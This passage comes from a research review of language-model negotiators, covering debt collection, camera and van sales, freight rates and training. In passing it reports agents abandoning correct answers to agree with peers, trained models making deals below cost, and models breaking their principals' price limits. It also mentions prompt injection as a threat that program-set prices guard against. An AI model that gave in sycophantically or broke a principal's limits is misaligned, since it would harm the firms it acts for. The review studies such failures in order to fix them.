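MADeN has none of these, since its agents share one model and the same facts, and its judge has no outside check on whether its advice is right. MADeN's improvement therefore probably came from extra computation or better prompting, both of which a single agent could have.

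Adding an agent may help more if it uses a different model. Zhang, Cui and colleagues repeated their tests with agents that switched at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The simplest debate method averaged 76.7% across nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% with only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% with only Llama. But GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher working alone, averaging 77.0% when it reasoned step by step.

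### Agents that give in to each other

A reviewer can't help much if it simply agrees with the agent it reviews. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied how often agents give in to one another in debates. It tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on common-sense questions and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice exam.

The researchers looked at debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent had the right answer. When two copies of Llama debated common-sense questions, 86% of these debates failed to end in agreement on that answer. Two copies of Qwen failed 82% of the time. (Not every failure was a case of giving in, because some pairs were still disagreeing at the end.)

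GPT-5-mini then rated how much each agent echoed the others without reasoning for itself. Agents with higher ratings abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902. The high correlation is not surprising, because switching to another agent's wrong answer raises both measures.

Adding a judge helped pairs of agents. On MMLU-Pro, two copies of Qwen scored 66.6% without a judge and 71.1% with one, but three copies without a judge scored 72.1%. On common-sense questions, a pair with a judge scored 86.7% and three copies without one scored 85.6%. The third agent made about the same difference whether it judged or joined the debate.

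Yao and colleagues gave the judge eight different personalities, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagreed to a "peacemaker" that put harmony first, and found little change in accuracy. MADeN's judge had a more specific task, because it was prompted to look for a particular mistake.

Agreement can also create false confidence. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. They scored 56.7%, and a vote that used fewer tokens scored 58.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the debaters unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A firm that treated unanimous approval as a sign of a safe offer would be misled much more often after a debate than after independent answers.

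### From exam questions to offers

These results apply only partly to negotiation. An exam question has one right answer, but the best counteroffer depends on what the other side will do next. Voting reduces random errors, but it also strengthens any habit that most of the answers share.

Suppose a model would accept the $8,800 bid for the van too early in 60% of its drafts. If it writes five independent drafts and follows the majority, it will accept too early 68% of the time. Voting is a strong baseline on exams because models are usually more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. But if a negotiator usually concedes too much, voting would make it do so more often. An instruction to look for excessive concessions could counteract that tendency, which is a good reason not to dismiss MADeN's judge because of the debate results.

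It also matters which agent defers to the other. In MADeN, the firm wants the communicating agent to defer to the judge if the judge's advice is sound. In Anthropic's shop, the supervisor approved most of the shopkeeper's requests. A study that counts only how often two agents agree would not show this difference.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a condition for when another round of discussion improves accuracy, and the same arithmetic applies to a reviewer. If a share *p* of the drafts is already sound, the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the bad ones and spoils a share *s* of the good ones, then review helps only when

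(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *s*.

Suppose the reviewer corrects 60% of bad drafts and spoils 20% of good ones. If half of the collector's drafts are good, review raises that share to 70%. If 90% are good, review lowers it to 78%. The same reviewer could therefore help a collector that gives away too much and harm one that already chooses its concessions well.

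## Does the correction carry over to other negotiations?

Wang and colleagues tested MADeN against one simulated debtor, played by Qwen-2.5-72B. No published study appears to have tested it in any negotiation other than debt, so the evidence on whether its benefits would carry over is indirect. A judging agent has more to correct when the negotiator's drafts are often too generous, and how generous they are depends partly on who is asking for concessions.

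### One collector, nine debtors

In a separate test of the ordinary single-model collector, Wang and colleagues kept Qwen-2.5-72B as the collector and varied the debtor across nine models.

| Debtor played by | Days to repay all | Creditor's Recovery Index | Debtor's Health Index | Comprehensive Collection Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B* | 369 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 296 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
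| GPT-4o | 313 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 269 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| o1-mini | 241 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 405 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Doubao-pro | 325 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| MiniMax | 485 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| SenseChat* | 734 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

*Wang and colleagues call these two debtors inconsistent.

The same collector scored from 0.60 to 0.85, depending on the debtor. Without the two inconsistent debtors, the range is 0.66 to 0.81. MADeN's gain over the single model was 0.068, less than half of that 0.15 spread.

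Some of the spread may be chance, because some models seem to have been tested on few debtors. The averages in days for Llama-3-70B all end in .33, as averages over only three debtors would, and those for SenseChat would fit ten. SenseChat's average of 734 days is the longest repayment the rules allow (14 days for the first payment and then 24 months of 30 days), so all its debtors must have got the most lenient schedule. Five of the nine models have averages that fit 50 debtors, as in the main benchmark. Scores among those five ranged from 0.74 to 0.80, still about as large a difference as MADeN made.

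A harder debtor could lower the scores of the single model and MADeN equally and leave the gain intact, so these figures don't show that MADeN would fail against another debtor. But there are reasons to expect the gain to change. With Doubao-pro as the debtor, the collector gave an average discount of 17%, so a judge that objects to discounts would have had much to correct. With o1-mini as the debtor, the single model already scored 0.85 for the creditor, the same as MADeN achieved against the Qwen debtor. Firmer terms could hardly have helped the creditor much, and the debtors were already in poor financial health.

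Wang and colleagues chose Qwen to play the debtor because it was one of the best open models for Chinese, the language of the negotiations. They recommend comparing simulated debtors with debtors played by people. Real debtors probably differ from each other at least as much as these models do. Even in DebtBench, where one model plays everybody, collectors reached a deal with 53% of confrontational debtors and 86% of cooperative ones.

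Changing the debtor model changes both what the debtor asks for and how it talks. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by using a program as the opponent, with wording that never affected its prices. All thirteen models took a smaller share of the surplus, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, when the wording revealed the program's bargaining stance than when it revealed little. Zhang and colleagues report that warm wording led models to over-concede, even though it was a sign that the other side was willing to compromise.

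A correction can carry over to a new counterpart, at least within one task. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* trained a Qwen buyer with rewards for surplus, then tested it against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not faced in training. The trained buyer scored 0.408, compared with −0.274 before training and 0.182 for GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role. Nobody has published an equivalent test for MADeN.

### No direct test outside debt

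Later work on debt collection cites MADeN without testing it. Long and colleagues criticise it for ignoring emotion, but they compared their own method with creditors that had no emotional strategy or a fixed one. Yang and colleagues also cite the study, but MADeN isn't among the sixteen collectors in their results.

The closest design tried on different kinds of negotiation is the scaffold in *PieArena*. Zhu and colleagues tested it on price negotiations and on contracts with several terms, and it helped weaker models most. The scaffold tracks and plans but has no judge. The manager agent in Anthropic's shop reviewed another agent's decisions, but it approved most requests for leniency.

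### Nine markets for a camera

The best evidence on how well a correction carries over between markets comes from a remedy that uses only one agent. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgoraBench, a benchmark in which one language model bargains with another to buy one of nine kinds of product, from cups to drones. The table gives the average scores of five older buyer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and, in brackets, the share of talks that ended in a deal.

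| Market | Special condition | One product | Several products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 1.20 (78%) | Not tested |
| Deceptive | Either side may mislead the other | 1.27 (79%) | 1.37 (89%) |
| Monopoly | There is only one seller | 1.17 (75%) | 1.24 (80%) |
| Instalment | The buyer can pay over time | 1.21 (83%) | 1.19 (84%) |
| Negative perception | The seller has a bad reputation | 1.10 (68%) | 1.37 (85%) |

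The last three markets also allow deception. The best buyer changed with the market. GPT-4o scored highest in the plain market, but Gemini 1.5 Pro beat it by 1.52 to 1.19 in the one-product instalment market.

The score, called MERIT, is

1.01 × (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) + 0.88 × (*a* − *p*)/(*a* − *s*) + 1.10 × *m*,

where *p* is the agreed price, *b* is the most the buyer will pay, *s* is the seller's cost and *a* is the seller's first asking price. The last term, *m*, measures how closely the product matches the one the buyer wanted, and it equals 1 when there is only one product. Oh and colleagues fitted the three weights to the choices of people who read pairs of negotiations and picked the one that was better for the buyer. A negotiation that ends without a deal scores zero.

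MERIT is a poor measure of over-concession because it can score a buyer that gains nothing above one that gains money, so readers also need the deal rates and prices. For example, one camera has an asking price of $550 and cost the seller $400, and the buyer will pay up to $500. Buying at $450 scores 0.51 + 0.59 + 1.10 = 2.20. Buying at $500 gains the buyer nothing but still scores 0.29 + 1.10 = 1.40. A buyer that always paid $500 would therefore outscore one that paid $450 half the time and walked away the other half, which would average 1.10, even though the second buyer would gain an average of $25 per attempt.

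Oh and colleagues also describe "irrational concessions", which are a different problem from giving too much away. In their example, a GPT-4o-mini buyer bids $480 for the camera, then $475, then $450, and finally $480 again, which the seller accepts. Lowering a bid is the opposite of conceding, and it teaches the seller not to take the buyer's offers seriously. A judge prompted to look for excessive concessions, like MADeN's, might well have found nothing wrong as the bids fell.

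### What carried over from market to market

The remedy is to include the MERIT formula in the buyer's prompt, with instructions to guess the seller's cost and aim for the highest score. Buyers given this prompt reasoned about what the seller could accept, while those given an ordinary prompt used tactics such as feigning disinterest.

Oh and colleagues report higher scores in most of the markets. Some of the improvement came from buyers conceding less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 99.8% of its single-product talks with either prompt, but the average price it paid fell from $295.00 to $281.50, and its gain per attempt rose from $6.10 to $19.60. In other cases, much of the improvement came from closing more deals. When Gemini 1.5 Flash bought from Gemini 1.5 Pro in the single-product markets, the share of talks that ended in a deal rose from 63% to nearly 100%.

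The gains varied by market. A language model compared transcripts and rated the new prompt above a fixed schedule of rising bids in 94% of cases in the deceptive market, but in only 71% in an instalment market, the one most like debt collection.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on negotiations that people had preferred, all from the deceptive market with several products. They then tested the model in all nine markets against a DeepSeek seller that was new to it. Because failed talks score zero, dividing the score by the deal rate gives the average score in the deals it closed.

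| gpt-oss-20b as buyer | Score, one product | Deals | Score per deal | Score, several products | Deals | Score per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.325 | 89.3% | 1.48 | 0.986 | 65.3% | 1.51 |
| Formula in the prompt | 1.413 | 91.3% | 1.55 | 1.410 | 86.6% | 1.63 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.332 | 89.6% | 1.49 | 1.459 | 93.1% | 1.57 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot in markets with several products, like the one in the training examples, but hardly at all in markets with one product. Even where it helped, the buyer mostly learned to reach agreement, since its score per deal rose only from 1.51 to 1.57. The formula improved deal terms in both kinds of market. This may be because the formula can be recalculated for each new case, while a fine-tuned model keeps habits that suited its training examples.

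Zhang and colleagues retested eleven models after replacing the artificial prices in their negotiations with price histories for 831 Amazon products, which made the bargaining range about ten times narrower relative to the prices on offer. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the stronger models tended to do better than before and the weaker ones worse. A correction that helps a weak model in an easy market may therefore not help it in a harder one.

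### A debt rule in a camera shop

Both of MADeN's extra agents follow a rule that a debtor who can pay in instalments shouldn't get a discount. This is sensible in debt collection, because the debtor already owes the full amount and is usually short of cash this month. Instalments solve that problem, and the lender only has to wait longer for the money.

Suppose a shop gave the same rule to the agent selling the camera. The buyer says $550 is too much. The judging agent notes that the buyer could manage eleven payments of $50, so it removes the discount. But the buyer doesn't think the camera is worth more than $500, and installments don't lower the total. The buyer leaves, and the shop loses a sale that could have earned it up to $100. In AgoraBench the seller's first asking price is always above the buyer's limit, so a seller that never gave a discount would sell nothing.

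Instalments would help if the buyer had only $500 on hand but could pay more later. The rule depends on why the other side can't agree. In debt collection, the reason is usually a temporary shortage of cash, which is unusual for a buyer in a shop.

A developer could write new rules for the camera shop, but then only MADeN's procedure of drafting and checking would carry over. Someone who understood the new market would have to supply the judge's criteria, which seem to produce much of the correction.

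### What changes when the domain changes

The planning agent's categories would be hard to adapt to a sale, because assets and prospects determine what a debtor can repay but not what a buyer will pay. The van buyer's limit is $10,000 because an equally good van is available elsewhere at that price, and the limit would be the same if the buyer were richer. A planning agent for the van sale would need to estimate the buyer's alternatives, which the buyer has good reason to hide.

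The other side's freedom to leave matters even more. A debtor who hangs up still owes the money and can be called again, but a van buyer who leaves may not come back. At the end of round 4, the van seller could take a guaranteed $800 of surplus or hold out for $1,100. Holding out pays only if the buyer is more than 73% likely to agree (800/1,100). A judge that warns against concessions without estimating that chance will be right if the buyer is keen but wrong if the buyer has another van to look at.

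On AgoraBench, the effect of the fixed schedule of bids depended on the buyer's model. Oh and colleagues tested the schedule, which rises steadily from half the buyer's limit to the full amount, with several models against the same DeepSeek seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 67% of its single-product talks and gained $40.60 per attempt, nearly seven times its gain with the ordinary prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 closed only 12% and gained $6.30, less than half its gain with the ordinary prompt.

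When there are several issues, a judge also has to assess how much a side loses by each concession, which may be nothing. The two sides may want the same thing without realizing it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites a review of 32 studies of human negotiators. In about one deal in five, negotiators who wanted the same outcome on an issue still failed to get it. A judge that treated every move towards the other side as a loss would make such mistakes more common.

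The judge could instead ask "What are we getting for this?", a question that might transfer well to these negotiations. Cosentino and colleagues found that models could work out what the other side valued and often gave it to them, but didn't consistently get something they valued in return. The side with more information often got less for its concessions than the other side did. The question would be a useful check on a job offer, a supply contract or a repayment plan. It would help less in a sale over price alone, where the only thing to get in return is the deal or a better bid.

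Debt collection also differs from a cash sale because the debtor may agree to a plan and then not pay. If a shorter repayment plan fails, the lender may recover less than it would have from a longer one, so extra time can benefit both sides. This gives a judge in a debt negotiation a reason to recommend some concessions that doesn't apply to a cash sale. AgoraBench's instalment market doesn't test this risk, because its score depends on the agreed price and product and ignores missed payments. The debt benchmarks model the risk only crudely, since they assume a steady income, which both research groups list as a limitation.

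Repeated dealings can be a reason to concede less or to concede more. A shop that gives a discount to anyone who asks will be asked more often, so a small concession can cost it many times over. But a supplier pushed to its limit this month may serve another customer first next month. MADeN's judge comments on the latest round of a single negotiation, with no record of earlier deals and no stake in later ones. To adapt it to repeated dealings, the judge would need the customer's history and instructions about how much the relationship is worth to the principal.

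### A test that would settle it

A convincing test would use the same agents in several domains that differ in these ways. Each domain would include some cases where the right result is no deal, so that a negotiator couldn't score well just by agreeing.

| Domain | What it would test | A case that should end without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue debt | Terms that the other side may later fail to meet | A debtor who can't complete any permitted plan |
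| Used van | Price alone, with a buyer who can leave | A buyer whose limit is below the dealer's $8,000 |
| Job offer | Trading one term for another | A candidate with a better offer than the employer can match |
| Monthly supply contract | The effect of one deal on the next | A supplier whose costs exceed the resale price |

The experiment would compare three versions of the negotiator: an ordinary single model; a single agent that plans, drafts and reviews its own messages; and a team of separate agents with the same instructions and amount of computation as that single agent. The researchers would write one set of general instructions before seeing the test cases, and each principal would add its own limits and priorities. The researchers would not tune the judge's prompt for each domain, because that would test their own skill at writing prompts.

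The counterparts should be people whose pay depends on the terms they get. Simulated counterparts would still be useful for a first round if there were several, and Zhang and colleagues' design is a good model for that. Every negotiator in their test faces the same 1,800 cases, and the programs on the other side have six different styles, one of them openly hostile. Albayaydh and Zhao similarly argue for varying the model under test, after a reproduction of an earlier negotiation benchmark showed that its results could depend on the model and the settings.

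The main measure should be the principal's surplus per attempt, including failed attempts, reported separately for each domain. If a judge helped the debt collector but hurt the van seller, an average over all four domains could hide the difference. For debts, the researchers would also have to wait to see which debtors paid.

Such a test would need about 400 negotiations for each version in each domain, or 4,800 in all. This assumes that the seller's share of the surplus typically varies by 25 percentage points from one negotiation to the next, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement.

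## What else can hold a model to its limits?

In MADeN, a judging agent can object to a discount, but nothing forces the communicating agent to drop it. A language model still writes the final offer, so a limit holds only as long as the model follows it. Some developers have instead let an ordinary program choose the price while the model writes the messages. Others have trained the model on good negotiations or rewarded it for good results.

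### A fixed schedule of bids

Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, had language models try to buy 930 Amazon products from a seller run on GPT-3.5. They set the seller's cost at each product's lowest recorded price and the buyer's budget at 80% of its highest.

The buyers' most obvious fault was a weak opening. GPT-4's first bid averaged 90% of its budget, and one buyer with a budget of $32 opened at $30. Many buyers also paid more than their budget, so all fourteen models lost money overall. (A graduate student on the research team who played the buyer opened much lower and did much better, but that was only one person.)

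The remedy, called OG-Narrator, has a program calculate each bid:

bid = budget × (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*/*T*),

where *t* is the turn and *T* is the last turn. If the seller asks for no more than this amount, the program accepts. Otherwise the program bids, and the language model writes a message to go with the bid. A van buyer with a limit of $10,000 would open at $5,000, bid $7,500 halfway through and reach $10,000 only at the end.

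The table covers products for which a deal was feasible. The average profits count failed talks as zero.

| Buyer | Talks ending in a deal, without → with the program | Buyer's average profit as a multiple of the bargaining range, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 34% → 90% | −0.15 → 1.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32% → 76% | −0.13 → 1.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 47% → 86% | −0.54 → 1.69 |
| Phi-2 | 14% → 88% | −0.01 → 2.21 |

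A buyer can't earn more than the bargaining range unless the seller sells below cost. Averages above 1 therefore mean that much of the profit came from a seller that broke its own limit. Narrow ranges also inflate these figures. If the budget is $100, the cost is $90 and the seller accepts $60, the buyer's $40 profit is four times the $10 range.

The schedule fixed the weak openings, but a better seller would have reduced the gains. It also ends at the full budget every time, so a seller who knew the rule could take the entire surplus by waiting.

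### A rule for freight rates

A freight broker hires carriers to haul loads and wants to pay them as little as possible. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom work for the logistics company Transportation Insight, wrote a rule that concedes at a different pace for each load. In round *t* of *T*, the broker offers

floor + (*t*/*T*)^(1/β) × (target − floor), with β = 3/*s*.

The floor is the lowest rate for the load, the target is the rate the broker hopes to settle at, and *s* is the gap between them as a percentage of the floor. When the gap is 3%, β is 1 and the broker concedes at a steady rate. The broker concedes later if the gap is wider and earlier if it is narrower.

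Here are the offers for two loads in a ten-round negotiation. The gap is 10% for the first load (β = 0.3) and 1% for the second (β = 3).

| Round | Floor $2,000, target $2,200 | Floor $2,000, target $2,020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,009 |
| 3 | $2,004 | $2,013 |
| 5 | $2,020 | $2,016 |
| 8 | $2,095 | $2,019 |
| 10 | $2,200 | $2,020 |

By round 5, the broker has made 10% of its possible concession on the wide-gap load and 79% on the narrow-gap load.

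Market prices can move during the talks. Suppose the broker's pricing system lowers the first load's target to $2,100 after round 8. The formula would give $2,084 for round 9, which is less than the $2,095 the broker has already offered, and the carrier would probably see that as bad faith. The rule instead finds the point on the new curve that matches or slightly exceeds the last offer and continues from there, so the broker offers $2,100. If the target had fallen to $2,080, the broker would have stayed at $2,095.

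Nguyen and colleagues prove that offers under this rule never go down. The program also accepts a carrier's rate only if it is at least as good as the broker's own next offer, so it can't pay more than the highest target set during the talks. The carrier's messages never reach the part of the system that sets prices, so a carrier can't move the price with a sad story or with *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in a message to take control of a model. But if the pricing system sets the target too high, the program will overpay.

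### What the guarantee cost

Nguyen and colleagues ran 105,000 simulated negotiations with five types of scripted carrier, changing the target once in each. In the table, savings are the share the broker kept of the range between the lowest and highest acceptable rates. Savings per attempt are the product of the two preceding columns.

| Broker's rule | Talks ending in a deal | Savings per deal | Savings per attempt | Offers withdrawn per 100 negotiations |
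|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow concessions (β = 0.6) | 66.0% | 72.2% | 47.7% | 7.4 |
| Steady concessions (β = 1) | 68.4% | 69.1% | 47.3% | 16.5 |
| Fast concessions (β = 2) | 72.3% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 26.2 |
| Adaptive rule | 65.1% | 69.0% | 44.9% | 0 |

The adaptive rule never withdrew an offer, but it saved the least per attempt. It adapted as intended, closing 68.4% of deals when the range was narrow and 60.6% when it was wide. The paper calls 68.4% the highest rate of any strategy, but the rule with fast concessions closed 72.3%, and its results hardly varied with the width of the range. The scripted carriers had no rule for walking out when a broker withdrew an offer, so the simulation may understate the value of consistency.

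In a smaller comparison, GPT-OSS 20B, an open 20-billion-parameter model, chose its own prices. It closed 69.6% of deals, compared with 64.4% for the adaptive rule, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule saved more per deal, 69.0% against 64.2%, so the model and the rule saved almost the same per attempt. The model withdrew offers an average of 2.6 times per negotiation.

The model did much better than the rule with stubborn carriers, reaching a deal with 32.9% of the scripted "hardliners", compared with 4.4% for the rule. The model's prompt explained that losing a load costs more than paying slightly too much and that it should concede faster near the deadline. The rule already followed its own timetable and could not offer a hardliner a little extra to save the deal.

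The rule also worked against carriers played by a language model, closing 75.8% of those negotiations with savings of 70.7%. This is evidence that the rule doesn't depend on scripted opponents, but all the negotiations were about a single freight rate, and no stronger model played the broker.

### More than one number

A concession curve is hard to extend to a negotiation with several terms. A firm could assign a value to each term and apply the curve to the total, but a debt collector could reach the same total with a small discount, a longer plan or a smaller first payment. The curve doesn't determine which of these to offer, and that choice is most of the collector's job because some debtors need more time than others.

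A formula can also miss facts that come up in conversation. Suppose a carrier wants $2,150 to collect a load today but would accept $2,050 tomorrow. If the customer doesn't mind waiting, tomorrow is the better deal. The freight formula has no input for the date, so someone has to notice the opportunity and change the target. Nguyen and colleagues list pickup times and payment terms as future extensions.

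A language model could read the messages and update the formula's inputs. But this would weaken the system's protection against persuasion, because a carrier could influence the price by lying about its costs. The firm could limit this risk by preventing the model from changing the ceiling.

A program can also enforce the limit without choosing the offers. In the van example, it would block any sale below $8,000, whether a single model or a team of agents had agreed to it. Such a check is easy to build if the model has to make and accept offers through structured commands, as in the experiments by Bergemann and colleagues. But it prevents only the worst of the four faults, because a seller that opens at $8,100 and accepts $8,001 would still pass.

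### What stronger bargaining looks like

Training could correct the other faults too, since a reward for a better final price also encourages better opening offers and slower concessions. The tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran shows how much models could improve. The table gives each model's average share of the surplus per attempt when a deal was feasible. All five models date from 2025.

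| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

The strongest bargainer, o3, also pushed weaker models into bad contracts. When no price could suit both sides, sellers facing o3 agreed to sell at a loss in 5.0% of cases on average, compared with 0.4% or less for sellers facing any other buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold to o3 at a loss in 9.5% of these cases, almost as often as GPT-4.1 did, but a second copy of o3 never did.

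### A reward that forgot the limit

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. Next, they attempted each negotiation with GPT-4.1 eight times, and the training made them more likely to repeat choices from the attempts that earned higher numerical rewards.

The reward was

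0.5 × valid commands + 0.5 × commands that ran correctly + 0.5 × consistency + share of the surplus.

The first three parts each run from 0 to 1. A model loses consistency points if it accepts or proposes terms worse than ones a party has already rejected. The share of the surplus counts as zero if there is no deal or the deal loses money.

Suppose the van seller makes no technical mistakes and stays consistent. Selling at $8,100 gives it 5% of the surplus and a reward of 1.55. Walking away earns 1.50, and so does selling at $7,900, which is $100 less than the dealer would have paid. The reward therefore encourages the model to close almost any deal and gives it no reason to walk away rather than take a loss.

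The results, all against GPT-4.1, fit this explanation.

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the surplus per deal | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller's feasible cases ending in a deal | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's rate of deals when none was feasible | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, and the reward training undid most of this. But imitation wasn't a clear success either, because the 14B seller walked away from half of the feasible deals. The highest average for any price bracket after imitation was 68% of the surplus. Even if the seller had kept that much in every deal it closed, it would have earned only 34% of the surplus per attempt, compared with 38% before training.

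Both the benefits and the harm carried over to negotiations with o3-mini, which was not an opponent in training. On items where the buyer's budget was in the lowest fifth, imitation raised the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini from 1.8% to 31.5%. After the reward training, the 8B seller made impossible deals with o3-mini in 6.5% of cases, a higher rate than before any training. The 14B seller did so in at most 0.25% of cases throughout. Bergemann and colleagues recommend adding an explicit penalty for breaking the limit.

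### One seller and three buyers

A later study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used such a penalty in training Qwen3-30B to sell a product to one of three buyers. The seller talks to each buyer privately and has seven messages in all, at most three for any one buyer. One buyer can pay 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80%, and another 100–115%, but the seller isn't told which is which. All three must open at 25–30% of the list price, so their first bids reveal little.

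The seller's reward is:

- for a sale at or above cost, (price − cost)/(list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1
- for no sale, 0
- for offering or accepting a price below cost, −1

A message in the wrong format also scores −1. If the van's list price were $10,600, selling it for $8,800 would score 0.31, walking away would score 0, and selling it for $7,900 would score −1. This reward is lower for a bad deal than for no deal, unlike the reward in the two-party study.

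The model learned to stay within its limit before it learned to bargain. In the first 12 of 72 training steps, the share of negotiations in which it went below cost fell from about 25% to 0.5%. Over the next 18 steps it closed more deals, mostly at prices close to cost. Its profit per deal rose only after that, as it learned to find the richest buyer and hold out for more.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained seller on 128 new products, twice each. They then changed the market by adding two buyers and two messages, drawing the budgets more freely, and letting buyers choose their own opening bids. In the table, profit per deal is given as a share of the gap between cost and list price.

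| Seller | Standard market: deals | Profit per deal | Below cost | Changed market: deals | Profit per deal | Below cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 82.8% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 70.7% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 35.5% | 4.8% | 14.8% | 73.7% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 68.0% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 42.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.3% | 16.2% | 35.9% | 75.0% | 34.6% | 16.4% |

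In the standard market, the trained seller's average reward was 0.580, nearly five times that of GPT-5.1, the best of the other models. The trained seller sold to the richest buyer in 99.5% of its deals, compared with 38.2% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 contacted more buyers but often settled for the middle one.

The lead shrank to 0.540 against 0.400 in the changed market, where the highest opening bid came from the richest buyer 64% of the time. The trained seller also lost far more sales there. It would sell about 71 of 100 products, while GPT-5.1 would sell about 95. The trained seller would still earn more in total, but a shop that needed to sell off its stock might prefer GPT-5.1.

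Having no breaches of the cost limit in 256 negotiations is impressive, but the true breach rate could still be about 1%. In the standard market, one buyer could always afford the list price, so we learn little from this test about how the seller behaves when it should turn down every buyer. Every failed negotiation there was therefore also a missed sale.

The buyers in both markets came from the single training run in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate*. They were tough opponents but more alike than real customers would be. That earlier study's trained agent also kept its advantage against counterparts with hostile personalities.

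### Training a debt collector to look ahead

Profit is too narrow a goal for a debt collector, whose lender may also care how the debtor is treated. DebtGPT, the 8-billion-parameter collector that Yang and colleagues built, therefore learned from a score with two parts:

*R* = *w*₁ × quality of the agreement for the lender + *w*₂ × the debtor's experience.

A formula scores the agreement, and a language model scores the conversation for empathy, respect, transparency and communication. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each score counts.

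After a judge picked promising replies, the researchers simulated the rest of the conversation for each one and calculated *R*. The reply with the higher score became the preferred one in a training pair. Suppose a debtor asks for 10% off, and one reply agrees while another asks about his income. The judge may like the generous reply, but if the question leads to full repayment over twelve months and leaves the debtor satisfied, the model is trained to prefer the question.

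DebtGPT improved on the untrained model mainly by closing more deals. Its collection efficiency, which measures how fast the money comes in, was also higher, at 1.07 against 0.96. But dividing by the share of talks that ended in a deal gives 1.31% of the debt per day before training and 1.27% after, so the deals it closed brought the money in no faster. Reaching agreement with more debtors on similar terms is valuable, but it doesn't correct over-concession within the deals.

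The debtors' average satisfaction, as scored by a language model, rose slightly from 7.17 to 7.29 out of 10. Yang and colleagues tested DebtGPT only on their own simulated debtors, and they warn that results based on one company's data may not apply in countries with different laws and customs.

### Choosing between them

No study has tested deliberation, fixed rules and training on the same task, so their gains can't be ranked directly. For a sale over price alone, a program that controls every offer and acceptance is the safest choice because it can guarantee that the limit is kept. A negotiation with several terms needs more judgement, so a firm could use a trained model or a team of agents, with a separate program to block terms outside the firm's limits.

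| Remedy | Evidence of effect | Cost per negotiation | Guarantee against breaching a limit | Tested transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent deliberation (MADeN) | Recovered more money with two Qwen models, but left debtors worse off | About three model calls per turn | None | None outside debt collection |
| Fixed rules (Xia and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues) | Much lower opening bids; in freight, about the same savings per attempt as a 20-billion-parameter model | At most one model call per turn, to write the message | Yes, if the limits are correct and the program controls every offer and acceptance | Scripted carriers and carriers played by a language model, on price alone |
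| Training (Bergemann and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; DebtGPT) | Large profit gains with several buyers; little net gain with one; more debt agreements on similar terms | Usually one model call per turn, after costly training | None, although the multi-buyer seller made no breaches in its tests | New products, opponents and budgets, but no new kind of negotiation |

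## Is conceding less always better?

A program can stop a model from going past a limit, but the lender still has to decide where to set it. The tightest limit isn't always the best, even for a lender that cares only about money, because a debtor who agrees to terms he can't meet may repay less than one who got easier terms.

### Six, twelve or eighteen months

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with one simulated debtor and three repayment plans that differ only in the number of monthly instalments. With six instalments, the debtor's assets fall below zero and he can't finish the plan. With 12 or 18, he repays everything and stays solvent, but repayment is much slower with 18. Wang and colleagues consider the 12-month plan the best balance.

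The table uses an invented debtor who owes 18,000 yuan, has 6,000 in savings and has 1,200 left each month after living costs. It ignores interest.

| Plan | Monthly instalment | Savings after 3 months | Savings after 12 months | Collected after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3,000 | 600 | Plan fails in month 4 | 9,000 |
| 12 months | 1,500 | 5,100 | 2,400 | 18,000 |
| 18 months | 1,000 | 6,600 | 8,400 | 12,000 |

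The lender collects half of its money instead of all of it because it insists on a six-month plan. The debtor needs more time to pay. A 10% discount wouldn't have saved the plan, since he would still have had nothing left after the fourth instalment.

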